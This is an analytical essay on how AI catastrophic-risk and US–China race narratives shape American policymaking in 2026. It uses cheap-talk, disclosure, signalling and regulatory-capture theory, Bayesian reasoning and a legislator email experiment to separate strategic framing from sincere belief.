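# Narratives about AI risk and competition in policymaking: what influence they have, and how to tell strategic framing from belief

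## The two stories told about AI, and the terms needed to study them

Americans arguing for or against policies on artificial intelligence (AI) draw on two stories in particular. The catastrophic-risk narrative is the claim that advanced AI could kill or disempower people on a vast scale, up to human extinction. The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are in a contest over AI that one of them will win. Critics of each story suspect that the people telling it are using it to gain money or power, and those people mostly reply that they believe it.

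Members of Congress heard both stories in the second week of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, resigned and said that people who work seriously on AI believe it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed and put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that a growing number of lawmakers then called for regulation. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that Washington needed to wake up, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked the Speaker of the House for a special session on AI. President Trump replied that he was not worried about extinction, but was worried that the country would be in a very bad position if it did not win the AI competition, as the Chinese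 news portal 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026). The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials also dismissed the warnings.

The dispute had changed little by 30 November. On that day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases, and the heads of OpenAI asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal had produced no new laws, only a voluntary accord that the companies had signed at the White House.

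One question is whether such stories influence policymakers. The extinction warnings may have changed minds in Congress. They may also have given lawmakers who already wanted rules a good opportunity to ask for them. A second question is whether the people telling the stories believe them. An outsider has to answer this separately, because a story can influence an audience whether or not the speaker believes it. Whether the story is true is a third question, because people sometimes say true things for bad reasons and sincere people are often wrong.

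### Frames, narratives and motives

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations and so suggests what the problem is and how to solve it. "AI is a matter of national security" is a frame. A narrative is a frame told as a story, with a threat, actors and an ending that some policy should bring about or prevent. The race narrative adds to the national-security frame a rival who is gaining ground, a Congress that can still respond and a future in which Beijing sets the world's technical standards.

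Strategic framing means choosing what to say for its effect on the audience, whether or not the speaker believes it. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described the temptation in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." A sincere belief is a claim that the speaker thinks is true and would act on without an audience. One person can do both at once. Someone who fears extinction and wants limits on chip sales may well talk to a defence committee about the Chinese army, choosing that argument to suit the audience, and may still believe it. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, argued in September that the country could strengthen AI safety without losing the race to China, according to the title of PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). That argument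 suits listeners with either worry, and we can't tell from it which one matters more to Warner.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to favour the interests of the firms they govern over the public's. The term describes an outcome, though people often use it to describe a motive. David Sacks complained that Amodei's proposals impose fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb, and that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. This could be true even if Amodei is wholly sincere, because a start-up that cannot pay for an audit is at the same disadvantage whatever the intentions behind the requirement. To establish capture, Sacks would also have to show that the public loses, though safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen point out, have long seen dangers in smaller models too, especially those that users can download and alter.

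### One bill under four frames

Suppose a senator introduces a bill. Before a company releases any AI model that cost more than $500 million to train, an outside laboratory must test the model and send the results to the Commerce Department. The bill contains nothing else.

Under an innovation frame, the problem with this bill is that it adds delay and expense. A colleague who sees it that way will propose a deadline for the testers, waivers for promising products, and preemption (a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, so that companies answer to one regulator). Under a competition frame, the problem is that Chinese developers face no such test. The natural amendment is to strike the requirement, or to keep it and add export controls (government limits on selling advanced chips abroad) to slow Chinese developers down too.

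A senator who thinks about AI in terms of ethics and present harm will find the $500 million threshold odd, because a cheap program that screens job applicants can discriminate as badly as an expensive one. This senator's amendment would drop the threshold, require audits of particular uses such as hiring and policing, and give the people affected a right of appeal. A senator who thinks in terms of catastrophic risk will find that the bill acts too late and does too little, because the laboratory can report a dangerous model but nobody can stop it. This second senator will want tests during training and an agency with the power to forbid a release.

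Real proposals follow the same lines. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, objects that a bill promoted in the name of innovation would create a mechanism for broad federal deregulation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would preempt state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group responded that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill at the far end of the catastrophic-risk frame, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and set up a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

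A frame narrows the choice of remedy without settling it, and the competition frame settles less than most. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* describes the different policies that members of Congress have justified by the race. Republicans have used it to argue for waivers of environmental rules for mineral refineries, faster permits, more coal power and lighter regulation, while Democrats who accuse the administration of giving the lead away have used it to argue for tighter chip controls. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues instead asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. That request makes much more sense if the main danger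 is one the two countries share than if it is that China wins.

### Who tells the stories, and what they stand to gain

Most of the claims in this debate come from seven groups. The table lists what each group could gain if policymakers accepted either story. Having something to gain is a reason to check a speaker's claims more carefully, but it does not show that the speaker is lying.

| Speakers | Possible gain from the race narrative | Possible gain from the catastrophic-risk narrative |
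|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Lighter rules, public money, quick approval of data centres, limits on Chinese rivals | Rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet; a name for caution; an impression that the product is very powerful |
| Chipmakers | Freer exports, if winning means that the world runs on American chips | Little; limits on training would cut demand |
| Investors | Government support for the build-out, and fewer rules on the firms they own | Gains for those who own firms ready to comply, losses for most others |
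| Defence contractors | Larger military budgets for AI | Some work on defences against AI-enabled attack |
| Safety organisations and their funders | A hearing from security-minded officials; support for chip controls | Donations, staff, standing, and the laws they seek |
| Critics focused on present harms | A target: they can attack the race as an excuse for deregulation | A target again, though talk of extinction may crowd out their own concerns |
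| Officials | Budgets, authority, a line of attack on opponents | New powers and agencies, public attention |

The defence contractors are the simplest case. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, has said that either America or its adversaries will own AI. Transformer presents these statements alongside a $249 million Pentagon deal for Scale in 2022, contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir, and a rise in the Defense Department's request for AI money from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The figures show that the companies had a motive, but not that the statements won the contracts, which the companies might have got on the merits of their software.

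Technology companies use the same story to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips, wants tighter controls. Each position suits the company's commercial interests, but a disinterested analyst could also hold either one. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It raised over $100 million, in part to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

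The map should include safety organisations on the same terms. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risk and since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded two research organisations, CSET and RAND, that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China. It also paid for a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. These claims come from Transformer, which discloses that the foundation is its primary funder. Its article criticises the race narrative, though it acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Readers should take Transformer's position into account, as they would any other source's.

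Critics of AI's present harms also have causes to advance and reputations to protect. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned that heavy borrowing for AI infrastructure could damage pensions, jobs and access to credit. IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the senators spent much of the same session on China and chips.

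Some officials tell these stories themselves, though they are usually treated as the audience. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the field by 2030, and reports that technology companies used the story against regulation from 2018. But Roll Call quotes Senator Ted Cruz warning a hearing in the fall of 2016 about ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia, so at least one influential lawmaker had arrived at the idea before the industry's campaign. Some officials also come from the groups that lobby them. Transformer describes David Sacks, who accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

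### What a speaker may believe

A speaker who tells one of these stories may be in any of four states. Some hold a belief that goes against their interest or is unrelated to it, such as an engineer who thinks her own company's product should not exist, or a retired official with nothing to sell. Others hold a belief that happens to match their interest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the survival of the free world was at stake in the contest with China, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. An observer could read the fund as the motive for the essay, or just as easily as what someone who believed the essay would do.

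Another case is exaggeration of a real belief. Someone who thinks China is a serious competitor in some uses of AI speaks of "war", or someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% talks as if it were likely. This is probably hard to detect, because the speaker can honestly defend the milder claim when pressed. The last case is assertion without belief. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build AI as capable as people, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one listener's judgement, and Altman may have been repeating a rumour he believed.

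The states apply to claims, not to people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) tells both stories within a few lines, saying that development must slow down enough for safety but also that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei could believe both, or believe one and overstate the other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that began the campaign, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has long argued for regulation, even when critics accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture.

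A speaker's interests can be as hard to identify as their beliefs. A company that delays its own product may not be acting against its interest, even if it seems to be. With the second essay, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in the first stage of training its next model, and a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that the wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-run cost of a delay, but it is a reason not to assume that restraint always hurts the firm that announces it. Economic theory offers the closer treatment needed to distinguish statements that anyone can make without loss from acts that would harm an insincere speaker too much to be worth taking.

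### What counts as influence

"The race narrative shaped policy" can mean at least four things. A story may influence attention, meaning which subjects officials spend time on. It may influence their opinions about what is true or desirable. It may influence votes or decisions, such as whether a bill passes or whether a president signs or shelves an order. And it may influence the wording of rules, such as whom they cover, when they take effect and what exceptions they allow.

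The September warnings clearly drew attention. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency", and the Sanders bill was public within two weeks. The four biggest laboratories also shifted, endorsing a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). None of this had produced a statute by early December.

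Opinion is harder to observe, because what officials repeat is poor evidence of what they think. At a hearing in January, Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained that talk of winning the race with China had become "commonplace" and asked what strategies supported it. The public record includes decisions but rarely explains what caused them. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill requiring certain chips to carry a mechanism that verifies their location, the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was about "winning the AI arms race". The idea of a race may have persuaded the members, or they may have wanted to stop smuggling and used a convenient phrase.

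A bill's wording gets the least notice but may matter most to a company. In the invented bill, raising the threshold from $500 million to $2 billion would exempt every developer between those figures, and senators could still give the same speeches about China or extinction.

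## What theory says about advice from people with a stake

A senator choosing between a $500 million and a $2 billion threshold knows less about AI than the people offering advice, most of whom would gain or lose from the decision. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly in cases involving job applicants, salesmen and regulated firms. Their models show how much a listener can learn from words alone and what would let the listener learn more, though they cannot show whether a particular person in the AI debate is sincere.

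### How much a biased adviser can say

Cheap talk is any statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener cannot check. Examples include a forecast that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and a forecast that China will overtake the United States within three years. Cheap talk can still be honest and correct.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much such statements can convey when speaker and listener want somewhat different things. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT, gives the standard version of the problem, which is easy to apply to AI. An adviser knows how dangerous a technology is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The regulator knows only that every value on the scale is equally likely. The adviser sends a message, and the regulator then chooses how strict a rule to write, also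 from 0 to 1.

The regulator wants the strictness of the rule, *a*, to equal the true danger, θ, and loses the square of any gap between them. The adviser wants the rule stricter than that by a fixed amount *b*, the adviser's bias. The regulator's payoff is therefore −(θ − *a*)² and the adviser's is −(θ + *b* − *a*)². Both know *b*.

Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the regulator takes the adviser's figures at face value. When the true danger is 0.5, the adviser wants a strictness of 0.6 and so reports a danger of 0.6. A regulator who knows about the bias will subtract 0.1, so the adviser has to report 0.7 to get the same rule, and the regulator then has to subtract 0.2. Exact figures cannot keep a stable meaning, because however much the regulator subtracts, the adviser gains by adding slightly more.

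Vague messages can keep an adviser honest. Suppose the adviser can say only "low" or "high", with a cutoff between them. The regulator's best response to either word is to set the rule at the midpoint of the range it covers. The arrangement is stable if an adviser who finds the danger exactly at the cutoff has no preference between the two words. When *b* is 0.1, that cutoff is 0.3. "Low" then means a danger between 0 and 0.3 and produces a rule of 0.15, while "high" means a danger between 0.3 and 1 and produces a rule of 0.65. An adviser at the cutoff would like a rule of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. An adviser who knows that the danger is 0.2 would like a rule of 0.3, and truthfully says "low" because saying "high" would produce a rule further from 0.3.

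A third message would not be stable at this level of bias. Wolitzky shows that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.4, and three ranges that grow by 0.4 each time do not fit between 0 and 1. Dean (2017) shows in *Cheap Talk* that, in general, *N* messages are possible only if 1/*N* is greater than 2*b*(*N* − 1). The bias must therefore be below 1/4 for two messages and below 1/12 for three. The table applies these formulas to several advisers. Its last column gives the regulator's average squared error, which would be zero if the regulator knew the truth.

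| Adviser's bias | What each message can mean | Resulting rules | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 | 0.07; 0.30; 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.3; 0.3 to 1 | 0.15; 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.1; 0.1 to 1 | 0.05; 0.55 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| −0.1 (wants laxer rules) | 0 to 0.7; 0.7 to 1 | 0.35; 0.85 | 0.031 |

The bias also hurts the adviser. If an adviser with a bias of 0.1 could guarantee to report the exact truth, the adviser's average loss would be 0.01. With two vague messages, it is about 0.041. Someone who expects to advise the same committee for years therefore has a selfish reason to build a reputation for accuracy, if the committee can later find out who was right.

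The second and last rows suggest how to listen to people whose leanings are well known. When an adviser who favours regulation says that the danger is low, that rules out 70% of the scale, whereas "high" rules out only 30%. For an adviser who opposes regulation, "high" is the more precise message. A safety campaigner who calls a model harmless, or an AI investor who calls one dangerous, therefore gives a lawmaker more information than either does by repeating their usual position. The usual position is still informative if the bias is moderate. After hearing "high" from the pro-regulation adviser, the regulator sets the rule at 0.65, instead of the 0.5 it would choose without advice. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the regulator should write the same rule whatever the adviser says.

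The same reasoning applies to the race narrative. In the survey *Signaling Games* (2007), Sobel, one of the model's two inventors, gives the example of an adviser who wants to spend somewhat more on a public project than the government wants to. A defence contractor describing China's progress in AI to a committee that sets the military budget fits that description well.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that the listener knows the adviser's bias. Lawmakers mostly have to guess it, and much of the quarrel between David Sacks and Dario Amodei is over how biased Amodei is. A lawmaker who overestimates the bias ignores good information, and one who underestimates it writes a rule that favors the adviser. The second assumption is that the adviser knows the truth, but nobody knows the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, so even an unbiased adviser can offer only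 an opinion.

Some advisers want the same thing whatever the facts are. A company may oppose any rule even if its product is dangerous, and a campaigner may want a ban even if the product is safe. Sobel shows that if every type of speaker ranks the listener's choices in the same way, cheap talk about a single quantity conveys nothing, because every speaker sends whichever message works best. Comparisons can still be informative. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who has two goods and only wants to make a sale. The seller can truthfully say which good is better, since either answer serves the seller equally well, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By analogy, a group that always wants more done about AI might still be a good guide to whether misuse in biology is a bigger danger than misuse in hacking. But Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because even a slight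 preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says. A group with more staff working on biology may have a similar preference.

### Claims that the listener can check

Some claims about AI can be checked. If a developer reports that its model refused 98% of requests for help with a weapon, or that a Chinese model matched it on some test, another laboratory can repeat the work. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a speaker who can withhold facts but cannot misstate them, and gave a firm facing its regulator as one example.

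The listener does much better than in cheap talk. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and an agency assumes that any developer who publishes nothing has the average score of 50. Every developer above 50 then has a reason to publish. Those who stay silent now average 25, and once the agency lowers its assumption to match, everyone above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing. By then the listener assumes the worst about anyone who stays silent, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the speaker does best to disclose everything.

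Milgrom makes clear that this depends heavily on the listener's ability to detect that something is missing. An agency that does not know whether a developer ran a particular test can't conclude much from the absence of a result, because the developer may have had nothing to report. In a second version of the model, the listener can absorb only a few of the available facts, and the speaker presents the most favourable ones. A congressional office with one technology adviser and a 300-page safety report is in roughly that position. So is an agency that can test an AI model only with the developer's tools and explanations. People who worry about information capture, the influence that firms gain because regulators depend on them for technical knowledge, are concerned about this kind of dependence, which can arise without anyone lying.

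The invented bill from the previous section would help with this problem by sending an outside laboratory's results to the Commerce Department, so that officials could check some of what developers now only assert. It would not help them check long-range forecasts, which make up a large part of both the catastrophic-risk narrative and the race narrative.

### Asking a second adviser

Committees often deal with biased witnesses by inviting several. *A model of expertise* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2001) analyses when this helps, using a formal model in which a decision-maker consults two informed experts in turn. In this model, consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, a single round of advice does not reveal everything the experts know, though an extended debate in which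 each can rebut the other may.

On this account, a panel of a chipmaker, a cloud company and a venture capitalist who all want fewer rules can teach a committee little more than one of them could alone. The same is true of three safety organisations that want the same law. But this result assumes that the experts all have the same information. If the cloud company has seen attacks that the chipmaker has not, the committee can learn something from each of them, even though they share a bias.

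*A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* reverses the advice about whom to invite when the decision-maker cannot do the job and has to hand it to one of two biased experts, neither of whom knows everything. A second expert can then be useful even if equally biased or more biased than the first, and the decision-maker prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones. This model is closer to a legislature that lets an industry body or a safety institute write the technical standard, while the 2001 model is closer to one that hears both sides and then writes the rule itself.

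Wolitzky also describes how to get the full truth from two advisers at once by threatening an outcome both would hate if their reports differ. When the advisers have large biases and there is only one issue, the threat stops working once there is a small chance that an adviser is honestly mistaken. Honest mistakes about AI are common, so a lawmaker should not treat disagreement between two experts as proof that one is lying.

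### Acts that a pretender would not copy

A speaker whose words carry little weight can instead send a costly signal, an act that would not be worth imitating for someone who did not hold the belief. Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 with a model of education, which Sobel explains. Employers can see degrees but not ability. If studying is easier for able people, some amount of it will be worth the higher wage to them but not to less able people. The degree then reveals ability even if the student learned nothing useful.

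Studying has to be hard if the employer is to learn anything from it, but difficulty alone is not enough. If it were equally hard for everybody, and the wage made it worthwhile, everybody would study and the employer would learn nothing. Economists call this pooling, as opposed to separation, in which different types of people act differently.

An act usually costs an AI company about the same amount of money whether it believes in the danger or only pretends to. A six-month delay, for example, loses the same sales either way. But a believer and a pretender value what they get for the money differently. Suppose a delay costs a developer $500 million in sales and earns it goodwill among customers and officials worth $300 million. A developer that sees no danger would lose $200 million, so it would not delay. A developer that believes the delay prevents harm, and would pay $400 million to prevent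 it, comes out $200 million ahead. In this case, an observer can tell the two apart by whether they delay.

If the goodwill is instead worth $600 million, even the developer that sees no danger comes out $100 million ahead by delaying, so an observer can no longer infer anything about belief from the delay. Praise from lawmakers, a rising share price and easier recruitment of researchers can all have this effect, so the observer has to estimate what the developer gained from the act as well as what it cost.

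Signals of this kind are also wasteful. In Sobel's standard case, nearly every type of speaker would be better off if the listener knew the truth, because nobody would have to spend anything to prove it. A sincere company that faces ruthless competitors may not be able to afford a convincing signal, so failing to send one is only weak evidence that a company is insincere.

### Why moralists and merchants back the same rule

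So far the speakers have acted alone, but in politics they form coalitions, and some coalitions include people with very different reasons for joining. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) described this pattern from experience. Yandle, an economist, joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators about costs and to have industry's support. Some industry representatives instead feared that the council would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules.

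Yandle uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, and the law sends customers to the bootleggers. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. The two groups don't need to meet or like each other, and the Baptists may be both sincere and right about drinking.

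People who apply this theory to AI usually cast safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. The race narrative fits it equally well. Officials and analysts who fear a world run by Beijing can supply the moral case for faster permits, bigger military budgets or lighter rules, while data-centre builders, defence contractors and investors profit. Export controls on chips also have both kinds of supporter, since they appeal to people who worry about the Chinese army and protect American developers from Chinese rivals. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of the theory by a later regulator, finds the pattern in every administration but notes that the moral arguments that win can vary dramatically from one to the next. This would give companies a reason to change their story when the White House changes hands, even if their interests stay the same.

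Yandle's labels fit individuals less neatly than they fit groups. A founder who fears extinction and owns a tenth of a company that would profit from regulation is both a Baptist by belief and a bootlegger by financial interest.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can gain from a rule that costs it money. A large firm that wants to weaken competitors can cut its prices below cost and hope to outlast them, but it loses money at once and may never earn it back. Raising competitors' costs is safer because it works even if they stay in business. Higher costs make them produce less straight away, and the large firm can then raise its price or sell more. One method the paper mentions is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the large firm almost nothing.

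The strategy can pay even when the large firm's own costs go up. It is enough for the market price to rise by more than the firm's average cost. In Salop and Scheffman's model of one large firm and many small ones, this happens when the rise in the small firms' marginal cost, divided by the rise in the large firm's average cost, is greater than

1 + ε / ((1 − σ)ε_s).

Here σ is the large firm's share of the market, ε measures how much customers cut back when the price rises, and ε_s measures how strongly the small firms' output responds to price. When σ is 0.5, ε is 1 and ε_s is 2, the expression equals 2. If a testing rule then adds $1 to the large firm's cost per unit and $5 to each small firm's, the price rises by about $2.50. The large firm makes about $1.50 more per unit if its sales stay the same.

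The formula shows what accusations of regulatory capture depend on. If customers can easily go elsewhere, ε is large and the price hardly rises. An American testing rule would then do little for a large American developer whose customers can switch to Chinese models that the rule does not cover. A developer that wanted the rule for profit would also want those foreign models kept out, but so would one that thought they were dangerous. The size of the developers covered also matters. A rule that applies only above $500 million in training costs raises the expenses of the largest laboratories but not those of small ones, which is the opposite of what the strategy needs. It could still help the strongest of the large laboratories against the weakest.

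David Sacks's complaint about Amodei's plan concerned fixed costs, such as an audit that costs the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that economists have traditionally focused on costs that grow with output. A fixed cost harms competition mainly by driving small companies out or discouraging new ones from starting, since it does not directly make a small company produce less. Anyone making Sacks's argument should therefore be able to say which companies would leave the market or stay out of it.

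### Putting numbers on sincerity

All this gives an observer reasons to doubt what people say and some idea of which acts to look for. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, makes it possible to say how much a given act should count. The observer starts with the odds that a speaker is a believer and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

odds after the act = odds before × (share of believers who would do it ÷ share of pretenders who would do it).

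Suppose an observer initially thinks a chief executive is equally likely to believe in catastrophic risk or to be pretending. If the executive then does something that 80% of believers and 20% of pretenders would do, the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds of sincerity go from even to 4 to 1, so its probability rises from 50% to 80%. If the executive instead gives a moving speech that 95% of both groups would give, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. Milgrom calls evidence neutral when it is equally likely whatever the truth is. Such evidence should not change any listener's opinion.

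People who start with different estimates will still disagree after seeing the same act. A critic who began at 20% moves up to 50%, and an admirer who began at 80% moves up to 94%. Both have reasoned correctly, though each may think the other is being stubborn.

Failure to act is evidence too, but often much weaker. Suppose 10% of researchers who believe their company is building something deadly would resign over it, and 1% of those who only say they believe it would. A resignation would then raise the probability that a researcher is sincere from a prior of 50% to 91%. Staying would lower it only to about 48%, because most believers stay too. Critics can fairly ask why worried employees don't quit, but the fact that employees stay should not change critics' minds much unless they think most believers would quit.

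Multiplying the ratios is safe only when the pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the speaker's type is fixed. Three independent acts, each four times as likely from a believer as from a pretender, would turn even odds into odds of 64 to 1 that the speaker is a believer, or more than 98%. But suppose a company decides to make caution part of its brand, and so publishes a safety policy, hires a safety team and endorses a bill. If both believers and pretenders that published the policy would always have done the other two as well, the correct odds are still 4 to 1. In a middling case, suppose 90% of believers and 75% of pretenders that have published a policy also hire a team. Hiring the team then has a ratio of only 1.2 and raises the probability from 80% to about 83%. The same caution applies to signs of insincerity, since a lobbying contract, a donation to a super PAC and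 a friendly op-ed may all come out of one meeting.

The percentages are hard to defend because nobody has a collection of known pretenders to count. An observer can try several values and should report the range of results. If 60% of believers and 30% of pretenders would do the act, the probability that the actor is a believer is 67% rather than 80%. A critic who writes the numbers down also has to say what a believer would have done differently, which accusations of hype often leave out. Actual conduct by developers, investors and safety organisations is harder to score than these invented examples.

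The two types are also a simplification. Someone who exaggerates a real fear belongs partly to both, and experiments on self-persuasion suggest that people can come to believe what they have an incentive to argue. People who have persuaded themselves would pass the test, and they should, because it detects whether speakers believe what they say, however they came to believe it.

### When a motive bears on the truth

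If the test leads an observer to conclude that a chief executive who warns about AI is pretending, the observer has learned something about the executive but not about how dangerous AI is. That danger depends on what the systems can do and how people use them. Likewise, a contractor who exaggerates China's progress in AI to win a contract does not change how much progress China has made.

A listener can still go wrong by treating a bad motive as evidence that the claim is false. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. An expert says it could. The lawmaker believes the expert would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, and so raises the estimate to 79%. The lawmaker then learns that the expert's employer sells protection against such viruses and that the expert would have said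 the same thing whether or not it was true. The testimony is therefore uninformative, and the estimate should return to 30%. Lowering it further, say to 5%, would treat the expert's financial interest as evidence that the model is safe.

Milgrom's argument implies an exception. If the expert had test results that would settle the matter and could easily have shown them, but did not, the lawmaker has a reason to go below 30%. The missing evidence justifies this, and it would justify the same suspicion of an expert with no financial interest.

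When a listener can check a claim, the speaker's motive is mostly useful for deciding where to look. For example, the listener might read a bill's exemptions before its preamble, or ask who chose the benchmark in a chart about China. Once someone competent has checked the claim, the speaker's reasons for making it no longer matter. The same is true of an argument the listener can follow step by step, because its validity does not depend on who makes it.

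Motive matters much more when the listener has to take the speaker's word. A developer may describe what an unreleased model did in an internal test, or an official may cite secret intelligence. A researcher may estimate the chance of catastrophe using judgement they cannot fully put into words. In these cases the speaker's reliability is a large part of the evidence, and the likelihood ratio for the testimony depends on what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different.

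Promises are even harder to assess, because lawmakers cannot use documents to verify them in advance. When a company says it will stop training if a model looks dangerous, and asks Congress to accept that promise in place of a law, lawmakers have to judge what the company will want when stopping would mean losing its lead.

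## Experiments on legislators

The most direct way to find out how legislators respond to advice is to vary what they hear and watch what they do. Ordinary lobbying is poor evidence because lobbyists often approach people who already agree with them. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign who gets which message, so a later difference between large groups is probably an effect of the message. Such experiments are rare, and most concern state or local politicians and subjects other than AI.

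### Six emails about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran the experiment that bears most directly on the AI debate, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, about one for every state legislator in the country. The emails offered further reading and an invitation to a webinar on AI for state legislators that December.

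The emails came in six versions. Two told a story, two gave expert information with a fact sheet, and two only described the think tank and linked to its website. In each pair, one email used a competition frame, which stressed the economy and geopolitics, and the other used an ethics frame, which stressed AI's effects on society. Schiff and Schiff write in an article for a London School of Economics blog that one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, which is close to the race narrative. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for the webinar or attended it.

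Engagement was 34% higher among offices that received a story, and 28% higher among those that received expert information, than among offices that received only background on the think tank. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories work better than expert information.

Both percentages are relative, so their practical size depends on how many offices in the control group engaged. Suppose the groups were equal in size and 5% of the control group engaged, or about 122 of 2,433 offices. A story would then have brought in about 41 more offices than the control email did, a gain of 1.7 percentage points, and expert information about 34 more. If the control rate was 20%, the story's 34% increase would mean about 165 more offices, a gain of 6.8 percentage points.

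The control email linked to an organisation's website, whereas the other emails offered something to read about AI, so some of the 34% increase may reflect interest in the subject rather than the effect of a story. The comparison between stories and expert information is fairer, and it shows no difference. Trials of emails to legislators about substance use had a similar result. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* reports that legislators clicked more often when senders added a story from their own lives, but that somebody else's story did not help and sometimes reduced engagement. This suggests that a researcher who describes leaving an AI company might get more attention than a campaign group that tells the researcher's story, though nobody has tried this with AI.

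The two frames did about equally well, regardless of party. This does not support Samm Sacks's remark that attaching the word China to anything will get it done, at least when it comes to getting an email read. But the experiment could have missed a real difference between the frames. If about 6% of all offices engaged, the margin of error on a comparison between two halves of the sample would be about one percentage point either way, so one frame could have drawn nearly a fifth more engagement than the other without the researchers detecting it.

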